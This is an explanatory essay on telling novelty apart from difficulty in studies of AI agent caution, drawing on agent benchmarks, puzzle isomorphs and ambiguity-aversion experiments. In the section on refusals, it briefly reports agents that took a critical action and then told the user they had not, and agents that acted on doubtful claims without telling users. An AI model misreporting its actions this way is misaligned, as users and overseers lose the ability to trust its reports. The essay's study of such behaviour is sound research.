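# Separating novelty from task difficulty in studies of AI agent caution

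## Why caution, novelty and difficulty are hard to tell apart

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search a database, run commands or delete files for a user. To study how careful agents are, researchers often compare their behavior in familiar and unfamiliar settings. Unfamiliar settings are usually also harder, so it is difficult to tell whether a change in caution comes from the novelty or the difficulty.

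Suppose an agent's job is to delete customer records older than seven years. In one run it uses SQL, the standard query language for databases, which it saw many times in training. It counts the matching rows, deletes them and reports back. In another run the same records are behind an in-house tool that the agent has never seen. This time it lists the records before each deletion and asks the user whether to include archived accounts. The agent may have been more careful because the tool was unfamiliar. Or the tool may be harder to use, so the agent's first commands failed, and it would have checked just as much after the same failures in SQL.

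Agents may also behave differently with two tools because the tools display different things. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. Among 18 agents that reliably acted when only one record matched, the agents went ahead in 65% of runs when the search returned one reservation plus a count of two, but in only 24% when it listed both, although the request was no more unusual in one case than in the other. (The newest Claude and GPT models in the study opened the second record and never went ahead in either case.) So a researcher who swaps one tool for another has to check what each displays before attributing a difference in caution to novelty or difficulty.

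### What counts as caution

Caution here means behaviour that gives up speed or expected task value to lower the chance of a bad outcome. In an agent's log, it can appear as checks, questions to the user, refusals, or reversible steps taken in place of permanent ones. A check, or verification, is an action meant to test whether a planned or completed step is right.

Raw counts of checks mislead when one task has more steps than another. An agent that makes 10 checks around 5 deletions in one task and 20 checks around 20 deletions in another has doubled its count, but it has gone from two checks per deletion to one. Checks per consequential action is a better measure, but it requires knowing which actions are consequential. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 263 task pairs, sorts its tools in advance into 246 that only look things up, 119 that validate something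 without changing it, and 176 that change the state of the environment. Researchers can use the number of calls to the state-changing tools as the denominator.

Even then, the numerator can include steps that aren't verification. An agent using an unfamiliar tool may have to read the manual to learn how to write a delete command, so reading it is not a check on the deletion. A study that counts such reading as verification will record caution whenever an agent has to learn a new tool.

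Dividing by the number of actions does not remove the effect of difficulty from the measure either. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure that makes an agent write down how a state-changing action could be wrong, then look for evidence of it before acting. Counting only reads it had not already made, the agent averaged 0.76 reads per verification on tasks it completed and 0.91 on tasks it failed. Under a rival procedure that looks for evidence in favour of the action, it averaged 0.33 on completed tasks and 0.26 on failed ones. Both procedures force the agent to verify, so these rates are weak evidence of how much it would check if left alone. They do suggest that a normalised rate can still vary with task difficulty, and not always in the expected direction.

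Reversible actions are awkward to score because an agent can be cautious in choosing one yet fail to tell the user about its doubt. Zhao and colleagues propose a standard under which an agent may act on a doubtful claim if it has seen that the claim holds, if the user has answered the question, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Choosing a reversible action and staying silent does not meet the standard. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 of the older agents, those that had been holding back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs.

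Refusals have the opposite problem, since an agent that cannot do a task may look cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary task with a version in which one change makes acting wrong, and they report how often a model holds back on the changed version when it completed the ordinary one. The median model still failed to hold back in 41% of these cases. This design partly controls for ability, but the pairs do not vary familiarity. They also found that in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the critical action and then told the user it had not, so counting refusals from the final message alone would have scored those runs as cautious.

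### Novelty, and two meanings of difficulty

Novelty is how much a task or environment differs from what the agent has encountered in training or earlier in the session, and familiarity is the opposite. For example, the in-house deletion tool is new to the agent on the first call and much less new by the fortieth.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty more narrowly, for agents that work in a computer terminal. It counts an environment as novel when a change breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to work, such as the assumption that the agent can write to a certain folder. The same change is irrelevant to an agent that never writes there. Under the broader definition used here, a tool with unfamiliar names is also novel, even if it breaks nothing. Such tools may let researchers vary familiarity without adding work. Familiarity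 is hard to measure directly because developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers rely on proxies such as how often something appears on the public web.

Difficulty has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Structural difficulty depends only on the task, not on what the solver knows. One measure of it is the length of the shortest solution. Baseline success rate is the share of runs in which a given model solves a given task, so it depends on the model too. On the unaltered terminal tasks that Singh and colleagues took from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 succeeded 88.8% of the time and Mistral-Large-3 21.1%, even though the tasks' structural difficulty was the same for both models.

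Shift ciphers can be difficult in one of these two senses but not the other. Such a cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader decodes it by moving the letters back. A shift of 13 takes the most steps to undo, because any larger shift is quicker to undo by going forward. It is also the most common shift on the web, where forum users hide puzzle answers with it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 0.50 or above on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 0.03 on every other shift. GPT-4 almost never solved a shift of 2, though it is structurally much easier than a shift of 13.

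In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) then had GPT-4 write out its steps. Average accuracy was 32%. It generally fell as the number of steps rose but spiked at 13, so both structure and familiarity affected performance. The same model was nearly perfect on a version of the task that had the same underlying structure but used numbers instead of letters. These experiments measure success, not caution, and the models are old, but the distinction between structure and familiarity does not depend on how well current models read ciphers.

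A better-known example separates novelty from difficulty less clearly. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but failed a River Crossing puzzle of 11. The study suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) fairly objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought. Structural difficulty includes length, the number of options at each step and how hard each choice is, and two different puzzles seldom match on all of these. The original study also warns against comparing across its puzzles. With ciphers, by contrast, the operation is the same at every shift and only the number of steps changes.

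### Two routes from novelty to caution

Novelty can raise caution directly, when the agent notices that a tool is unfamiliar and checks more for that reason. It can also raise caution indirectly by making the task harder, so that the agent makes errors, or expects to, and checks more because of them. Both can happen in the same run.

There is evidence that novelty lowers success. Across seven models, Singh and colleagues found that average success on one set of terminal tasks fell from 84.1% in the original environments to 53.4% in altered ones. The drop probably overstates the effect of novelty, because they kept only alterations that defeated a known working solution. The figures also don't show whether the agents checked more as they failed more. That depends on what the agents notice, since an agent can respond to difficulty only if it has some sign of it.

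The total effect of novelty on caution is the full change in caution when an agent moves from a familiar setting to a novel one, including any change caused by a difference in difficulty. The direct effect is the change that remains when difficulty is held constant. Suppose an agent makes 0.5 checks per deletion in SQL, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and 1.4 with the in-house tool, where it succeeds 70% of the time. The total effect is 0.9 checks per deletion. If the agent makes 1.1 checks per deletion on harder SQL jobs, which it also completes 70% of the time, the direct effect at that level of difficulty is 0.3, and the other 0.6 comes from the increase in difficulty.

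An operator about to install the in-house tool wants the total effect, because the agent will have to deal with all the tool's difficulties. Someone asking whether the agent responds to unfamiliarity itself wants the direct effect. Neither effect is enough to tell whether the extra checks were worthwhile.

The direct effect also depends on which kind of difficulty the researcher holds fixed. Two tasks with identical structure can have very different success rates, as the ciphers show, so a comparison that fixes only structure still includes some of the effect of difficulty. Matching on success rate removes that part, but the novel task then usually has to be structurally simpler, and a simpler task may offer fewer occasions to check.

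Distinguishing novelty from difficulty matters most when an agent misjudges its own chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on 1,140 coding tasks, yet most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. But such estimates adjust too little as tasks get harder. In *Blind Spots* (2026), all models predicted less success on the harder of two terminal benchmarks, but their actual success fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 percentage points. That comparison concerns difficulty, not novelty. On unfamiliar question sets, *CALIBER* (2026) finds that confidence remains imperfectly matched to accuracy even after training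 designed to improve the match. Caution that responds to novelty itself would protect an agent where its error estimates are least reliable.

Caution that depends on apparent difficulty fails when an unfamiliar task looks easy. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents to name handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a guaranteed 0.25 for an action that amounts to asking for help. They then showed the agents images of clothes and letters. A policy that followed a single best guess about rewards asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. Their most cautious policy planned for the worst of 20 sampled guesses. When it planned for one image at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothes, 68% of the letters and 2% of ordinary digits. It did not ask about letters such as o, s and z, which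 resemble 0, 5 and 2. Those letters were as new to the agent as any others, but the policy relied only on whether the sampled guesses agreed, and they presumably agreed on these letters.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested edits that address a file by line number after the file had shifted by one line. The edits corrupted 99.1% of files and raised no error. The test compared edit formats and did not study how agents behave, but an agent that checks only after an error message would have had no reason to check these files.

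Decision theorists make a related distinction between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. Both mean giving up expected value, either to avoid a spread of outcomes whose probabilities are known (risk aversion) or to avoid outcomes whose probabilities are unknown (ambiguity aversion). Extra checking looks like risk aversion on a hard job with a long track record, and more like ambiguity aversion on an unfamiliar job with no track record.

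### The two-by-two grid

A task can be familiar or unfamiliar, and easy or hard, which gives four combinations. The grid below shows examples of them, using versions of the deletion job and shift ciphers. Difficulty here means structural difficulty.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Delete by date from one table in SQL; a cipher shift of 3 | Delete across nine linked tables in SQL; a cipher shift of 13 |
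| **Novel** | Delete by date from one table with the in-house tool; a cipher shift of 2 | Delete across nine linked tables with the in-house tool; a cipher shift of 12 |

The usual comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both familiarity and difficulty. Moving down a column changes familiarity but keeps the task's structure the same, while moving along a row changes only difficulty. The effect of familiarity may differ between the two columns. For example, an agent might be careful with an unfamiliar tool only on complicated tasks. A study needs all four cells to calculate that difference.

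A researcher filling in the grid has to specify which measure of difficulty the columns use. If they use the number of steps, the ciphers occupy all four cells. If they use GPT-4's success rate in 2023, the shifts of 3 and 13 both belong at the top left and the shifts of 2 and 12 both at the bottom right, leaving the other two cells empty. To find a novel cipher that was also easy for that model, a researcher would have had to change the task or give the model more help.

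## Puzzles with the same structure and different stories

To fill the grid, a researcher needs tasks that differ in familiarity but share a structure. In the 1970s, psychologists worked out a general way to make them by retelling a puzzle as a different story. The retold puzzle is an isomorphic variant of the original, which means that it has the same possible positions, legal moves and solutions. The psychologists wanted to know what makes a problem hard, so they measured how long people took to solve each version and did not measure caution. As with the shift ciphers, difficulty changed a great deal while the structure stayed the same.

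### One puzzle in three versions

In 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon published the first of a series of papers on puzzles with the same structure and different stories, which Simon and Hayes (1976) called problem isomorphs. They started from the Tower of Hanoi, using a version with three pegs and three disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may not put a disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the rules fix the order of the disks on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible positions.

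In the retold versions, three monsters of different sizes hold globes, and each wants to end up with a globe of its own size. The monsters pass the globes to one another in Monster Move and change the sizes of the globes they hold in Monster Change. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of both puzzles, which correspond to the rules of the tower as follows.

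| | Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver moves or changes | A disk | A globe | The size of a monster's globe |
| Where it can go | Three pegs | Three monsters | Three sizes |
| What may move | The smallest disk on a peg | The largest globe a monster holds | Among globes of equal size, the one with the largest monster |
| What the rules forbid | Putting a disk on a smaller disk | Passing a globe to a monster that holds a larger one | Giving a globe the same size as a larger monster's globe |

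The order of sizes is reversed. The smallest disk corresponds to the largest globe in Monster Move and to the largest monster in Monster Change.

Suppose the small disk is on top of the large disk on the first peg, the medium disk is on the second peg, and the third peg is empty. The solver moves the small disk onto the medium one. The move is legal because the small disk was on top and the medium disk is bigger.

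In Monster Move, the first monster holds a large globe and a small globe, and the second monster holds a medium globe. The solver passes the large globe to the second monster. This is legal because the large globe is the larger of the first monster's two globes, and the second monster holds nothing larger.

In Monster Change, each peg becomes a globe size, for example small for the first peg, medium for the second and large for the third. If the large and small monsters hold small globes and the medium monster holds a medium globe, the solver can change the large monster's globe from small to medium. This is legal because the large monster is the bigger of the two with small globes, and the only monster that already has a medium globe is smaller.

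A solver who had the table could turn any solution of the tower puzzle into a solution of either monster puzzle, but the people in the experiments had only the story and its rules.

### Where the extra time goes

In Hayes and Simon's experiments, people took about twice as long on Monster Change as on Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested more versions in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985). The hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original Tower of Hanoi, with disks and pegs. Every version has the same number of positions and the same shortest solution length, so neither can explain these differences.

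The factor of 16 is hard to interpret because the tower also gives the solver physical objects to look at. The factor of two in solving time between the monster stories is more informative because the stories are about equally strange. So two isomorphic variants can differ in difficulty even when neither is more familiar, and a researcher who finds that people do worse on a retold task can't assume that unfamiliarity is the reason.

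Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced the difference to how much a person has to keep in mind to tell whether a move is legal. In one experiment, they briefly showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal. People took longer when they had to picture more objects. In Monster Move, people were fairly quick to compare two globes belonging to the same monster and slower when the globes belonged to different monsters. Monster Change is harder still, because the person has to imagine the globe at its new size before making any comparison.

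These delays were too short to account for the gap by themselves. People spent most of each attempt in an exploratory phase, in which they moved slowly, broke rules and ended up as far from the goal as when they began. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution. This final run was nearly free of errors and took about the same time in every version, so the gap between versions came almost entirely from the exploratory phase.

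Before the final run, people gained the ability to plan two moves together. For example, a solver may have to move a large globe out of the way before giving the medium globe to the medium monster. The shortest solution took five moves, and people's timing in the final run was long-short, then long-short-short, as would be expected if they paused to plan a pair of moves and then carried it out. This pattern did not appear during exploration.

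Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model to explain how people acquire this ability. The model's working memory holds about five items, shared among the rule in use, the objects and places pictured, and any intermediate goals. A rule that the model has not yet learned takes up three or four items in Monster Move and four or five in Monster Change, so a single Monster Change rule can fill the memory and leave no room for the globes. Each time the model breaks a rule, it takes back the move and receives the rule again, and with some probability the rule then shrinks to one item.

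They estimated the sizes of the rules mainly from the grammar of the sentences, and partly from how long people took to learn to repeat or paraphrase them. If the model is right, practicing the rules alone should shorten exploration and remove much of the gap. The final runs were similar across versions, which supports this, since by then people had learned the rules. The psychologist John Anderson has offered a different explanation, based on how much effort it takes to plan ahead compared with taking whatever step seems to lead closer to the goal. Kotovsky and Kushmerick think the limits of memory made planning nearly impossible.

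The way a puzzle is displayed also affects how hard it is. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could manipulate the objects in Monster Change directly solved it in half the time of those using paper and pencil. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had practised on a Move puzzle got no benefit from it on their first attempt at a Change puzzle, despite the shared structure, but did by their third. An agent given two variants in one session might also carry something over from the first to the second, so researchers should vary the order or start a new session for each.

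People slowed down in the exploratory phase of an unfamiliar puzzle because the rules were hard to apply, not because they were cautious. They started moving before they knew the rules and made illegal moves as a result. Breaking a rule also had little consequence, since they only had to take the move back and read the rule again. Someone who timed only the moves might mistake this slowness for caution, so a measure of caution would have to record something else, such as how often people reread a rule before they moved.

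### When the story supplies knowledge

A new story can also make a problem easier if it draws on something people already know. The best-known example is the card-selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and the rule is that a card with an A has a 3 on its other side. The person has to pick which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is broken. The answer is A and 2, because the 2 might have an A on its back. People often pick the 3, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its back.

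Griggs and Cox (1982) compared an abstract rule like this one with a rule about drinking age. In the drinking-age version, each card represents a person in a bar, with their drink on one side and their age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, Coke, 22 and 16. The cards to turn over are beer and 16. Roughly three-quarters of the students solved this version, and none solved the abstract one. These success rates don't measure how careful the students were.

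The two versions match card for card, with beer corresponding to A, Coke to B, 22 to 3 and 16 to 2. But they differ in more than familiarity. The students knew what a drinking law is for and who tends to break it, so they had a reason to check the 16-year-old. They also had to catch people breaking a law, whereas with the letters and numbers they had to test a statement that might be false. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole difference in results to familiarity.

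Agents get knowledge from the names in their environment in the same way. An agent can infer what a command called "delete" will do, but it can't do this for one called "op7". If it checks more before using "op7", it may be reacting to the missing information. Researchers who rename the actions in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, face the same problem.

### Matched problems for language models

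Two benchmarks from 2026 test language models on matched problems. One keeps a problem's steps and changes the field of science, and the other keeps the questions about a text and changes the people, places and numbers in it. Both score answers as right or wrong, so their main results are about success.

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) contains 144 pairs of science problems that need the same kind of steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the solver calculates the pressure of a gas from its amount, temperature and volume, then the pH of a weak acid from its concentration and acid constant. Both problems require recalling a formula and putting in the values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the second problem of each pair, and a panel of three models rated how well the two matched in logic and difficulty.

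The gas and acid problems match less closely than the monster puzzles do. The gas problem needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. Even if a model can state both formulas, one calculation could still be harder for it.

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They compared a reasoning model with a standard one five times, using models from 2024 and 2025. Two of the comparisons used the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. In 69 cases across the five comparisons, the reasoning model solved at least one problem of a pair that the standard model had missed. In 63 of those cases, it improved on only one of the two problems. They conclude that reasoning modes mostly help models retrieve the facts of a field, since better logic should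 have helped with both problems.

The data don't support a conclusion this strong. If the standard model had already solved one problem of a pair, the reasoning model could improve only on the other, and the case still counted as an effect of knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound. Some of the gains may also be due to chance. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 20 it had solved. Random changes like these would seldom affect both problems in a pair.

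ISOSCI also doesn't mark either problem in a pair as the familiar one. GPT-4o-mini solved 69.3% of the physics problems and 54.2% of the earth-science ones, but this is weak evidence that it knew physics better. The physics problems came from existing benchmarks, while Claude wrote all the earth-science problems, and with about 70 problems per field, the margins of error overlap.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, varied familiarity more directly. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented copies of every text by replacing its names, places, dates and quantities. To keep the copies coherent, they preserved the order of events and made sure that parts still added up to their totals. They searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented people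 and places did not exist.

All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did worse on the invented copies, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details, the models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop they report, 15.7 points, is for one small model on one type of question.

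Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions on the invented copies matched the real answer, which suggests that the models rarely skipped the reasoning and answered from memory. They conclude that familiarity helps in a less direct way, but leave open how. More reasoning did not close the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 at the two higher ones.

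They also tried replacing only some of the details. Accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as the rest changed too. A half-changed text contains false claims about real people and places, so the model has to handle conflicts with its memory as well as unfamiliar names. An agent study could create the same conflict by accident, for instance by naming a delete command "archive".

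This kind of replacement is attractive for studying caution because the overall gap in accuracy is small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers more than nine in ten questions correctly in both versions. If it were much more careful with the invented one, the difference in success would be a weak explanation, but it couldn't be ruled out entirely because the error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

*MemoReason* comes closest to testing caution with questions whose answers are not in the text, which the model should decline to answer. On the reasoning questions of this kind, two models correctly declined more often with invented texts, one did so less often, and the other six showed no clear change. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint, though not a statistically significant one, that models decline more readily when the subject is invented. They suggest that a model can fill gaps about a real subject from memory,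 but not about an invented one. If so, it would decline more often on invented subjects without being more cautious. Comparing how often models decline questions that the text does answer would help distinguish this from a change in caution, since a more cautious model would probably decline more of those too.

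## Bets matched on the chance of being right

Isomorphic puzzles keep a task's structure fixed, but people's chances of solving them still vary. Decision researchers instead fix the chance of success, or at least the chance people think they have, and vary how well people know the subject. Participants choose between bets or price them, so the results show which risks people accept, not how often they succeed.

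### Ellsberg's urns

The experiments grew out of a problem that the economist Daniel Ellsberg posed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In its simplest form, one urn holds 50 red and 50 green balls, and a second holds 100 red and green balls in an unknown mix. A person guesses a color, chooses either urn, draws a ball from it without looking, and wins $20 if the guess is right. People tend to prefer the first urn, whichever color they guess.

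Beliefs about the odds can't explain this. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. If they would also rather bet on green from the first urn, they seem to think the same about green. But the chances of red and green in the second urn must add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%.

The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion. If people are averse to ambiguity in general, they should be reluctant to bet on most of their own judgments, since they rarely know the exact odds of being right.

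### A bet on an answer or on a lottery

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested this with 55 students and 30 four-choice general-knowledge questions. Students picked an answer and stated their confidence in it, from 25% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. On half of the questions, they then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence. For an answer given with 75% confidence, the lottery paid if the student drew one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100.

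Students chose to bet on their own answers rather than the lottery more often when they were more confident. Those playing for money did so 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or lower, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or higher. Among students who took part for course credit, the share rose from 22% to 69%. This pattern doesn't fit students who cared only about the chance of winning, who would have no reason to favor either bet, or students who were averse to ambiguity, who would always take the lottery. In a repeat of the experiment, highly confident students still chose their own answers 70% of the time when the lottery offered a 6% better chance.

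In this experiment, students found the questions they knew most about easiest, so the results can't separate knowledge from difficulty. In later experiments, Heath and Tversky therefore asked people to rate their knowledge and confidence separately. At the 1988 Republican convention, 100 volunteers estimated George Bush's chances of winning each of 13 states. At every level of confidence, the volunteers were more willing to bet on their predictions for the states they knew better.

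In another experiment, 108 students made predictions about 12 future events, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. They estimated the chance that each prediction was right and said whether they knew the subject well. The table shows how often they chose to bet on their prediction rather than on a lottery with the same stated chance of winning.

| | Less than 50% confident | At least 50% confident |
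|---|---|---|
| **Knew the subject well** | 61% | 69% |
| **Knew little about it** | 36% | 58% |

This resembles the grid of familiar and novel tasks, with stated confidence as the measure of difficulty. Knowing the subject raised the share by 25 percentage points when people thought they were probably wrong, and by 11 points when they thought they were probably right. Difficulty alone can't explain these differences, because each lottery's chance of winning matched the person's stated confidence in the prediction.

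Heath and Tversky then recruited 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football but not both. The students ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning, from 1 (best) to 3. Bets on their strong subject had an average rank of 1.64, lotteries 2.12 and bets on their weak subject 2.23. Ambiguity aversion could explain why they preferred lotteries to bets on their weak subject, but not why they preferred bets on their strong subject to lotteries, because the odds in their strong subject were vague too. Heath and Tversky concluded that, at the same judged chance, people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable, which they called the competence hypothesis.

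Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) point out that most tests of this hypothesis also varied other things, such as how much control people had over the outcome. When they separated these factors in three experiments, competence and ambiguity each had its own effect. So an agent that is careful with a new tool could be responding to its lack of knowledge, the unknown odds, or both.

Heath and Tversky's main explanation is about credit and blame. A football expert who loses a bet can call the result an upset, while someone who knows nothing about football looks ignorant. They also suggest that people have learned from experience that they do better in situations they understand, and keep expecting this even when the odds are equal.

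The second explanation matters more for agents, because an agent could learn the same habit in training if unfamiliar tools usually caused more errors. It would then be more careful with unfamiliar tools even when they were no harder to use. A study would correctly count this as a direct effect of novelty, although the habit began as a response to difficulty.

These choices are related to caution but are not quite the same thing, since a lottery with the same odds is no safer than betting on the answer. Choosing the lottery is more like handing a job to someone who is just as likely to fail. A researcher could give an agent a similar choice by asking it to estimate its chance of completing a deletion job, then offering to pass the job to a backup system with that success rate. If the agent handed over more jobs that used the in-house tool than jobs that used SQL, even when its estimates were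 the same, those estimates would not explain the difference.

### When stated confidence is wrong

The design's weak point is that people's stated confidence may not match their real chance of being right. In the general-knowledge experiment, the students playing for money were 60% confident on average but got only 47% of the questions right, so the lotteries were better bets than the answers they were supposed to match.

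The size of the error can also differ between subjects. The students who knew either politics or football were more overconfident in their strong subject. Across all the sets of bets, the lotteries would have won 69% of the time, predictions in the weak subject 64%, and predictions in the strong subject 60%. The students still preferred to bet on their strong subject, so a higher real chance of winning can't explain their preference.

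The chances people state may also differ from what they believe. A student who says 70% for both a football game and an election may privately be surer about the football. Betting on the football would then reflect that greater confidence, even though the stated chances were equal.

Heath and Tversky's last experiment avoids this problem because participants didn't have to state how confident they were. Heath and Tversky asked 68 students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. One group priced a bet that New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart by air, and another priced a bet that they are less than 2,500 miles apart. Two other groups priced matching bets about Beijing and Bangkok, using a distance of 3,000 miles.

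The chances a person gives to "more" and "less" should add up to 100%, whatever they believe about a distance. If people price each bet at its expected value, the prices of the two opposite bets should therefore average $7.50, whether or not they know the cities. Across 12 such sets, the average was $7.12 for familiar subjects and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones. The Stanford students would pay a median of $7.50 to bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates lived in campus housing, and $10 to bet against it. For a similar statement about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the prices were $3 and $7. Beliefs about the odds can't explain why people would pay more for both sides of a familiar question than for both sides of an unfamiliar one.

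Miscalibration could be a bigger problem in agent studies, since the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far more overconfident than these students. Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance of success with both SQL and the in-house tool, but succeeds 78% of the time with SQL and 45% with the in-house tool. It will meet more errors with the in-house tool and may check more because of them. A researcher who relied on the agent's estimates would wrongly attribute the extra checks to novelty. Matching tasks on measured success rates avoids this, but it requires many trial runs.

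### Clear and vague bets, together and apart

People can also react differently to an unfamiliar bet depending on whether they see a familiar one beside it. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, proposed that ambiguity aversion arises when people feel ignorant about a bet because they compare it with one they know more about, or compare themselves with someone who knows more.

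In one of their studies, whose results appear in Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, 141 Stanford students priced tickets to win $100 on a draw from a bag of 100 red and black poker chips. One bag held 50 chips of each color, and the other held an unknown mix. One group priced a ticket for each bag, and two other groups each priced a ticket for just one. The average prices were as follows.

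| | 50 red and 50 black | Unknown mix |
|---|---|---|
| **The same people priced both** | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| **Different people priced each** | $17.94 | $18.42 |

People who saw both bags would pay $9.49 more for the known mix. When each person priced only one bag, the difference almost disappeared and slightly favored the unknown mix.

Agent researchers face the same choice between joint and separate presentation. Starting a new session for each version of a task prevents the agent from carrying over what it learned, but may also remove the contrast that makes one version seem unfamiliar. The agent's caution might differ greatly between SQL and the in-house tool when both appear in one session, but not at all when each has its own session. A researcher could test for this with three groups of sessions, as Fox and Tversky did, with one group for each tool alone and one for both. The joint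 sessions are most relevant to an operator who plans to give an agent both tools at once.

Even separate sessions don't rule out comparison. Fox and Tversky acknowledged that a person who sees only the unknown mix may think of a 50–50 one, especially if they have seen the problem before. An agent could likewise compare a new tool with tools it knows from training.

Later studies cast doubt on whether the difference disappears when people see the bets separately. In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, Chow and Sarin (2001) found that the difference shrank but remained, and they describe Fox and Tversky's stronger result as fragile. In *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, Dolan and Jones had 93 people value gambles with a range of likelihoods and found no support for the theory.

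Arlo-Costa and Helzner found a large price difference even when people had priced only one bag. They gave 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University questionnaires that began with a ticket for either the known or the unknown mix, with a $55 prize. The average prices were $15.33 for the known mix and $5.42 for the unknown one on one pair of questionnaires, and $13.65 and $6.40 on the other. Each class section received only one version of the questionnaire, so differences between the classes may account for some of the price difference.

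In reply to findings like these, Fox and Weber argue that people may make a comparison even when the experiment doesn't prompt one. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any difference between separate groups could come from a comparison that nobody observed. Chow and Sarin's result supports the weaker conclusion that seeing both bets makes the difference larger. If agents behave similarly, researchers shouldn't directly compare effect sizes from joint sessions with those from separate sessions.

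The kind of uncertainty may matter too. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) argue that people dislike betting on their own ignorance only to the extent that the answer seems knowable. Heath and Tversky had found something similar when they offered 184 people a bet on a randomly chosen stock. Two-thirds preferred to guess whether its price would rise or fall the next day rather than whether it had risen or fallen the day before, which they didn't know but other people did.

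By this reasoning, an in-house tool without a manual should affect an agent differently from a network that fails at random, because someone knows how the tool works but nobody knows which request the network will drop next. A researcher who made an environment unfamiliar by adding random failures could miss an effect that an undocumented tool would produce.

People also differ greatly. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed how 154 people divided money among three assets, one with a known one-third chance of paying and two with unknown chances. They found mild ambiguity aversion on average. But a model that treats all three assets as equally likely to pay was the better fit for 45% of the people, and a model of ambiguity attitudes was the better fit for 43%. An average across several language models could hide a similar split.

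### The urn question for language models

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice like Ellsberg's, between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. They report near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason before answering. Their detailed results are for the small model Qwen3-4B, which strongly preferred the known odds.

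Qwen3-4B was not averse to risk in general. Given a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with known odds, it almost always took the option with the higher expected value. The study therefore separates ambiguity aversion from risk aversion in this model. Like the human experiments, it measures choices between bets rather than success.

The strength of the preference is less clear. Tak and colleagues matched the two gambles on expected value, so a model gave up nothing on average by choosing the known odds. A model that used known odds only to break ties would make the same choice every time. To measure the strength, a researcher could lower the known chance to 45% or 40% and see when the model switches, much as Heath and Tversky changed the odds of their lotteries. Tak and colleagues also presented both gambles together, the arrangement that produced the larger difference in people.

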